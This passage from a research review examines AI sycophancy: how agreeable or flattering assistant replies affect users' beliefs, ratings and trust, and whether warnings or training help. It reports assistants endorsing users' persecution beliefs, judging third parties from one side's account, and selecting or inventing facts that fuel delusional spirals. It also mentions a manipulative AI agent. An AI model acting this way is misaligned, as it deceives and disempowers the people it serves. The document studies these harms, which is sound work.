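Personalisation can also bring back sycophancy. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models with 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations containing personal details also raised it, even when they belonged to a different fictional user, but long analytical texts slightly lowered it. Personal material may therefore make a model more agreeable even when it reveals nothing about the user's views.

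Conlon and Schwardmann's late 2026 comparison of 102 models found no trend since 2024, and so no sign of a general decline in sycophancy. They recorded which arguments appeared in a first reply, whereas OpenAI graded replies for overall sycophancy, so the two results could both be right.

### Ratings of real conversations

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 work on preference data, later led a study of whether users approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three risks in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant: that users would come to believe something false, let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. They call these risks *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to think or do.

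In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In some of these, the assistant endorsed users' theories that others were persecuting them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

A separate sample contained more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three risks and across topics.

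The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values gave far fewer. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the researchers often identified the second group by their expressions of regret. But the first result suggests that people can approve of a conversation that misled them, presumably because they don't know they were misled.

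The link to sycophancy is indirect. An assistant that writes a complete break-up message for a user poses a risk by the researchers' definition, and the user may be grateful for the message whether or not the assistant took their side. Even when the assistant validated a false belief, the ratings can't show that users approved because of the validation, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and someone who felt uneasy about one may have closed it without rating it.

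High user ratings don't automatically produce a model that gives disempowering replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, and had an Anthropic preference model choose the best. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. The preference model rewards helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset some of the bias in raw user approval. But it did not select against disempowering replies.

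### How users describe and counter flattery

Users' discussions can show whether they recognise flattery, which ratings can't. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering July to December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy because many users don't know the term.

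Some users recognised flattery by its stock phrases, such as an opening line that calls an ordinary question beautiful. Others ran small tests. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Some rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed, pretended to be somebody else, or compared the reply with another assistant's.

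Many users who noticed flattery or excessive agreement tried to change the assistant's behaviour. In about 8% of the discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, users mentioned custom instructions or prompts for this purpose. Some told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. Others removed clues about the answer they hoped for, such as by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that bananas had made them ill. This could make the answer more balanced, but it also withholds information that a good adviser would need. Some people skipped over the compliments, moved to another assistant, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The researchers did not test whether any of these methods worked.

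Some users did not want the flattery removed. Some said that validation had helped them get through a mental health crisis or recognise abuse. Others feared that it encouraged delusions or led people to cut themselves off from friends. One user believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then abandoned it after learning that the praise was empty.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones. They counted emotional words, so the similar figures don't show that users are evenly divided. A complaint that quotes ChatGPT's "Beautiful" and "Perfect", for example, contains positive words too. The search terms also favoured people who had noticed flattery and cared enough to discuss it, so the forum data can't show how many users never notice it.

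Interviews by Bo and colleagues suggest that whether people notice sycophancy depends on the situation. Most of their students had missed it in the experiment, but when the interviewers asked about everyday chatbots, half of the students described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. People may notice such contradictions only over several conversations, or when someone asks about them.

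### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they expected from AI. This seems to conflict with the approval that agreeable replies receive.

People may say they want the truth but reward agreement because stating a value is easy and hearing an unwelcome truth is unpleasant. They may also do both without inconsistency, because they usually believe their own opinions are true. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. A survey could separate these explanations by asking people how an assistant should respond when they are mistaken, and comparing their answers with the replies they choose when they are actually mistaken.

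## Whether knowing that praise or agreement is unearned weakens its effect

Suppose a user thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good, and shows it to an assistant that praises 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Among 100 such plans, the assistant praises 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Four in five praised plans are good, so praise should raise the user's estimate to 80%. This is an application of *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

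P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) / P(praise)

A second assistant praises 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones. If half the plans are good, its praise should raise a user's estimate that a plan is good from 50% to only 0.475 / 0.90, or about 53%. A user who mistakes this assistant for the first one will raise the estimate to 80%, and that user's estimates will average 74% over many plans. A user who knows the second assistant's habits will correctly average 50%, because the estimate falls to 25% for the few plans it does not praise. Withheld praise is more informative than praise for this user because the assistant praises nearly everything.

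Praise from an assistant that praises every plan should leave the estimate at 50%. The flattery group in the 1997 experiment was in this position, because the experimenters had told them the computer's praise had no basis. A player following Bayes' rule would have learned nothing about their performance from the praise, but could still have enjoyed it.

### Correcting for an expected bias

Conlon and Schwardmann use a formal model to explain why their participants' choices moved closer together after talking to a sycophantic assistant. In the model, the assistant has some imperfect information about the best choice, s, and shifts its advice towards the user's leaning. Its message is

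m = s + βd

where d is +1 for a user who leans up and −1 for one who leans down, and β is the size of the shift. Users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄. They subtract that average from the message and combine the result with their own prior opinion, giving the advice a weight w that depends on how reliable it is. The gap between two users who lean in opposite directions then changes by

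w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap]

Two people might be deciding how much of $1,000 to put into a share fund. One is inclined to invest $700 and the other $300. The assistant's information supports investing $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's leaning, so it recommends $600 to one and $400 to the other. Both expect this shift and correctly work out the $500 figure. If they give that figure and their own leaning equal weight, they invest $600 and $400, and the gap between them shrinks from $400 to $200.

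If the assistant shifts its advice by $200 when users expect $100, the two people invest $650 and $350. The gap between them still shrinks, but by less. It would widen only if the assistant shifted its advice by more than $300. Sycophancy therefore affects choices only to the extent that users don't expect it, and it widens the gap only if this effect outweighs that of the useful information in the advice.

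The correction works so well partly because the message is a number, so users can subtract a known shift and recover the information behind it. They can't do this with the assistant that praises 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones, because it gives almost everyone the same compliment. Knowing these rates protects users from being misled, but they still can't tell which plans are good.

The model fits the experiment's main results, in which choices converged with the default-style assistant and hardly changed with the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular AI users converged more because they had learned how much bias to expect. But with the more sycophantic assistant, regular and occasional users converged equally little, by about 0.03 standard deviations. If occasional users had underestimated the bias, they should have converged less than regular users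 with that assistant too. Perhaps regular users instead give an assistant's advice more weight. In the model, extra weight makes little difference when the unexpected bias roughly cancels the convergence, as it seems to have done with the more sycophantic assistant.

Another comparison gives more support to the idea that users correct for bias. People who already used AI for personal advice converged by 0.11 standard deviations even with the more sycophantic assistant, while other people did not converge. Neither comparison tests the idea directly, which would require asking people how much bias they expected.

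### More confidence without more knowledge

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a user who expects no bias, tells an assistant their hypothesis, and receives an example. The sycophantic assistant draws the example from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased assistant would draw it from the real world. The user treats the sycophantic assistant's example as independent evidence.

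For example, suppose many people think a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Good restaurants get favourable reviews 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. This restaurant is good. Each person tells an assistant their hunch and asks for a review. If the assistant picks a real review at random, people's average belief that the restaurant is good rises from 50% to 68%.

A sycophantic assistant supplies the kind of review that would be typical if the person's hunch were right. On average, people who guessed "good" end up 68% confident in "good", and people who guessed "bad" end up 32% confident in it. The overall average is still 50%, so the group has learned nothing, but its members have become surer of their hunches. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any set of hypotheses, provided that people guess each one in proportion to how strongly they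 believe it. The examples then arrive in exactly the proportions people expected, so they can't move the average. An individual who sees repeated examples becomes more and more confident in a hypothesis that may be wrong.

To test this, they asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. All three numbers had to be even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, and its instructions differed between groups.

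| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and sees 8, 10, 12 will feel confirmed, whereas 2, 8, 14 would show them that they were wrong. Without instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate people's thinking and make them feel intelligent, but given no instructions about sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that compliments made it harder to find. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

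The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. The fivefold difference between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot is too large to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. About 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences, but this could explain only a small part of the gap.

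Batista and Griffiths suggest that the uninstructed chatbot may have chosen fitting examples because it interpreted a stated guess as a request to check it, rather than out of sycophancy. Nobody told participants that the chatbot might choose examples to suit them, so the experiment can't show whether knowing this would have helped.

### Spirals of belief

Some people have come to believe extraordinary falsehoods during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. The paper uses simulated conversations to test whether this could happen even to a perfectly rational user, and whether knowing about sycophancy would help.

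The simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false claim, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The assistant then finds two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Some replies are impartial and report one of these facts at random. The rest are sycophantic and report whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, even if the assistant has to invent it. The user updates their belief after each reply.

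Each fact multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, so an unsuspecting user must hear 12 more facts for the false claim than against it to become 99% sure of it. With an impartial assistant, this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. If every reply is sycophantic, it happens within 100 rounds in about half of conversations, because the user's first remark largely determines what they hear afterward. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the risk was measurably higher than with an impartial assistant. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements showing that 50% to 70% of real models' replies are sycophantic.

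Preventing the assistant from inventing facts lowers the risk but does not remove it. When the user voices the false view, the assistant can pick whichever of its two true facts supports that view. Only 40% of facts favour the false view, but the chance that both point the other way is 36%, so the user hears a true fact supporting it 64% of the time. As the user becomes more convinced, they voice the false view more often and hear more such facts.

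Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but has to work out during the conversation how often it is being sycophantic. If this user knew that every reply was sycophantic but true, each fact supporting their belief should multiply the odds in its favor by only 1.3, while each contrary fact should divide them by 2.25, because a sycophantic assistant is less likely to present contrary facts.

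Informed users became falsely certain much less often than unsuspecting ones. When the assistant could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, informed users were still at higher risk than with an impartial assistant. Their risk fell at higher rates of sycophancy because it became obvious. A truthful sycophantic assistant misled informed users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

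Chandra and colleagues emphasise that informed users remain vulnerable, but Bayes' rule limits how often they can go wrong. When people who interpret evidence correctly are 99% sure, they are mistaken at most 1% of the time. An informed user who starts undecided can therefore become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The risk can be higher at particular levels. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in this risk could affect many people because so many use chatbots.

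### Why the models reach different conclusions

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Batista and Griffiths | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias the user expects | The correct average | None | None, or an unknown amount |
| Content of the replies | Real information, shifted by a bias | Examples based on the user's guess | Impartial facts mixed with selected or invented ones |
| Exchanges | One | Repeated | 100 |
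| Main result | Users move closer together | Confidence grows without progress | Some users become sure of a falsehood |

Batista and Griffiths's model differs from Conlon and Schwardmann's mainly in what users know and in whether the replies contain any independent information. In Batista and Griffiths's model, users who knew that the examples only reflected their own guesses would ignore the examples and become no more confident. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, users' views could move further apart if they expected no bias and the assistant had little information of its own.

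The models also measure different things. Two groups' beliefs can move closer together on average while a few people become certain of something false, so finding convergence in an experiment doesn't rule out rare spirals. Help with a tax bill is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's model, while advice about a quarrel is closer to the situation Batista and Griffiths describe.

In all three models, users reason perfectly and care only about the truth. Real people also enjoy praise, and may not apply what they know about its source.

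### Discounting flattery and still liking the flatterer

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery with an obvious motive in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet from a new department store that complimented their sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, most recognised it as flattery intended to sell clothes.

Chan and Sengupta distinguished the opinion people reach after thinking from the one that comes to mind automatically. In one experiment, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the store, which left little time to correct a first impression. HKUST (2010) reports that these participants rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than those who had no time limit.

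In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, little more than the 50% expected if flattery made no difference. Of those who chose three days later, 80% did. Chan and Sengupta attribute the difference to the considered opinion becoming harder to recall, which left the automatic one to guide the choice. People may also have remembered a pleasant feeling about the store but forgotten why they had dismissed it. Researchers who measured only the immediate choice would have concluded that participants had discounted the flattery.

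The favourable automatic attitude also persisted after people heard bad news about the store, such as high prices, but the considered opinion did not. The automatic attitude was weaker in people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, and stronger in those who had written about something they wanted to change. This suggests that flattery appeals most to people who need reassurance. Someone who feels guilty about a quarrel and asks an assistant about it may need that reassurance, but nobody seems to have tried the writing exercise with an assistant.

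The results are about liking a store, so they don't show that people believed the compliments. But they suggest a reason telling people about flattery might change their stated opinion of an assistant more than their later choices. Lee's trivia experiments fit this explanation, since players stopped doubting a flattering computer when a second task kept them busy.

### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

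Researchers have tested how people respond when they know that a machine is speaking, and when they know that machines tend to flatter. In 1997, experimenters told the flattery group something more specific, that the compliments they received were unearned. People who know only that the speaker is a machine, or that machines tend to flatter, can't conclude that a particular compliment is unearned, because even a machine that tends to flatter can be right when it praises a plan.

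Telling people that an AI wrote a message generally does little to weaken its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), people read messages about public policies that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they labelled replies about quarrels. Earlier findings were more mixed. In one experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people considered arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI, especially compared with a human expert.

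The arguments in a message can persuade people regardless of who wrote it, as with the replies about quarrels. Praise alone contains no arguments, so its source should matter more, but these experiments did not test that.

### Knowing that machines tend to flatter

A warning about sycophancy lets users know that a chatbot's agreement may be unearned, and some proposed laws would require warnings on chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw the same warning plus a statement that such validation had harmed people's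 relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, of the two warnings compared with no label.

| Response | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
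| Wish to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Sense of being in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an assistant without reducing its influence. But the effects on the sense of being right were nearly as large as some of those on trust and objectivity, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. They had decided in advance that 0.15 would be the smallest effect that mattered. For the sense of being right, the confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.20, so a useful effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. In the earlier live chats by Cheng and colleagues, the gap between an agreeing and a disapproving assistant was about 0.6 standard deviations, so a reduction of 0.20 would remove only a third of it.

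The warnings also did not make people feel any less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that agreement may influence people through these feelings, or that people accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they themselves are affected. Agreement can also seem correct, as it did to the participants in the political experiments who considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased. People cannot tell from a general warning which of the assistant's remarks to distrust.

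Warnings can work when they give people a reason to resist an assistant that disagrees with them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Its arguments persuaded participants less after a short message saying that the model was biased against their side. This warning let them dismiss the arguments and keep their opinion, whereas people who take a sycophancy warning seriously have to give up support for their own view.

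More specific disclosures may also help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. The disclosures reduced both the agent's effect on people's beliefs and their trust in it. Even after everyone learned the agent's true incentive at the end, people who had seen the disclosures still trusted its advice less (d = 0.34 to 0.51). Learning about manipulation while it happens may therefore be more effective than learning about it afterwards. But the agent was trying to manipulate people, so the result may not apply to an assistant that merely agrees too readily.

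People can also notice sycophancy without a warning. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as replies became more validating. This suggests that people penalise excessive validation but reward moderate validation, including some that may be undeserved. People who notice sycophancy do not always discount it. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. They also quote a chatbot user from another study who described being manipulated, "just not in a bad way".

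Training aims to teach people how to act on this knowledge. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little chatbot experience complete four survival-ranking tasks, two before training and two after. In each task, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. All watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

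After participants received the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat their wrong choices at the same place in the ranking. The odds were about a quarter of those in the other group, after adjusting for differences before training. But GPT-4o still carried over participants' mistakes about as often in total, and participants' final rankings did not become detectably more accurate. With 60 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. It also can't show whether awareness of sycophancy helps by itself, because both groups had heard about it.

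This training changes the replies people receive, not how they respond to flattery. Most of the advice from Anthropic that Noshin and colleagues summarise, such as using neutral language, rephrasing questions and starting new conversations, also changes only the replies. A user who gets a more balanced reply has less need to discount it.

### Knowing that this particular praise is unearned

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 1997 condition with a modern assistant, telling people beforehand that its praise of their work would have no basis. Based on the early experiments, Du and colleagues expect people to respond warmly to chatbot flattery even when they recognise it as insincere, but this remains a prediction. Miura and Nittono did tell players that feedback from a supposed AI was random, but its messages were prewritten.

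Carro came closer to testing this for agreement. Users' trust fell when they learned that an agreeing version of ChatGPT had endorsed their mistakes. However, they learned this only after the assistant had agreed with them. Their trust may also have fallen because the wrong answers showed that the assistant was unreliable, which unearned praise doesn't necessarily show, since it can happen to be right.

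After the last question, Ibrahim and colleagues told participants that the experimenters had assigned the assistant's supportive stance and that it was not a real judgement of the participants' conduct. Giving a randomly chosen half of the participants this explanation before the final questions would show whether it changes how far they feel in the right. Giving it before the conversation would be closer to the 1997 design.

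An experiment on praise could ask people to submit a piece of writing and give two groups the same compliments. One group would be told that the assistant had based the compliments on their text, and the other that it gave them to everyone. A third group would receive a neutral reply. With about 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between sincere praise and flattery would extend a fifth of a standard deviation either way, compared with about three-quarters in the 1997 study. Asking participants about the assistant again a few days later would test whether those who dismissed the praise at first had come to like the assistant anyway, as Chan and Sengupta's shoppers did with the store.

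The compliments would have to be general enough to suit any text. Modern assistants usually praise details, such as a particular sentence or argument. A writer who knows the praise is automatic can still reread the sentence and decide it is good. Telling people that praise is unearned may therefore have less effect when the praise comes with reasons than it would have had on the players in 1997, whose computer could not judge anything they typed.
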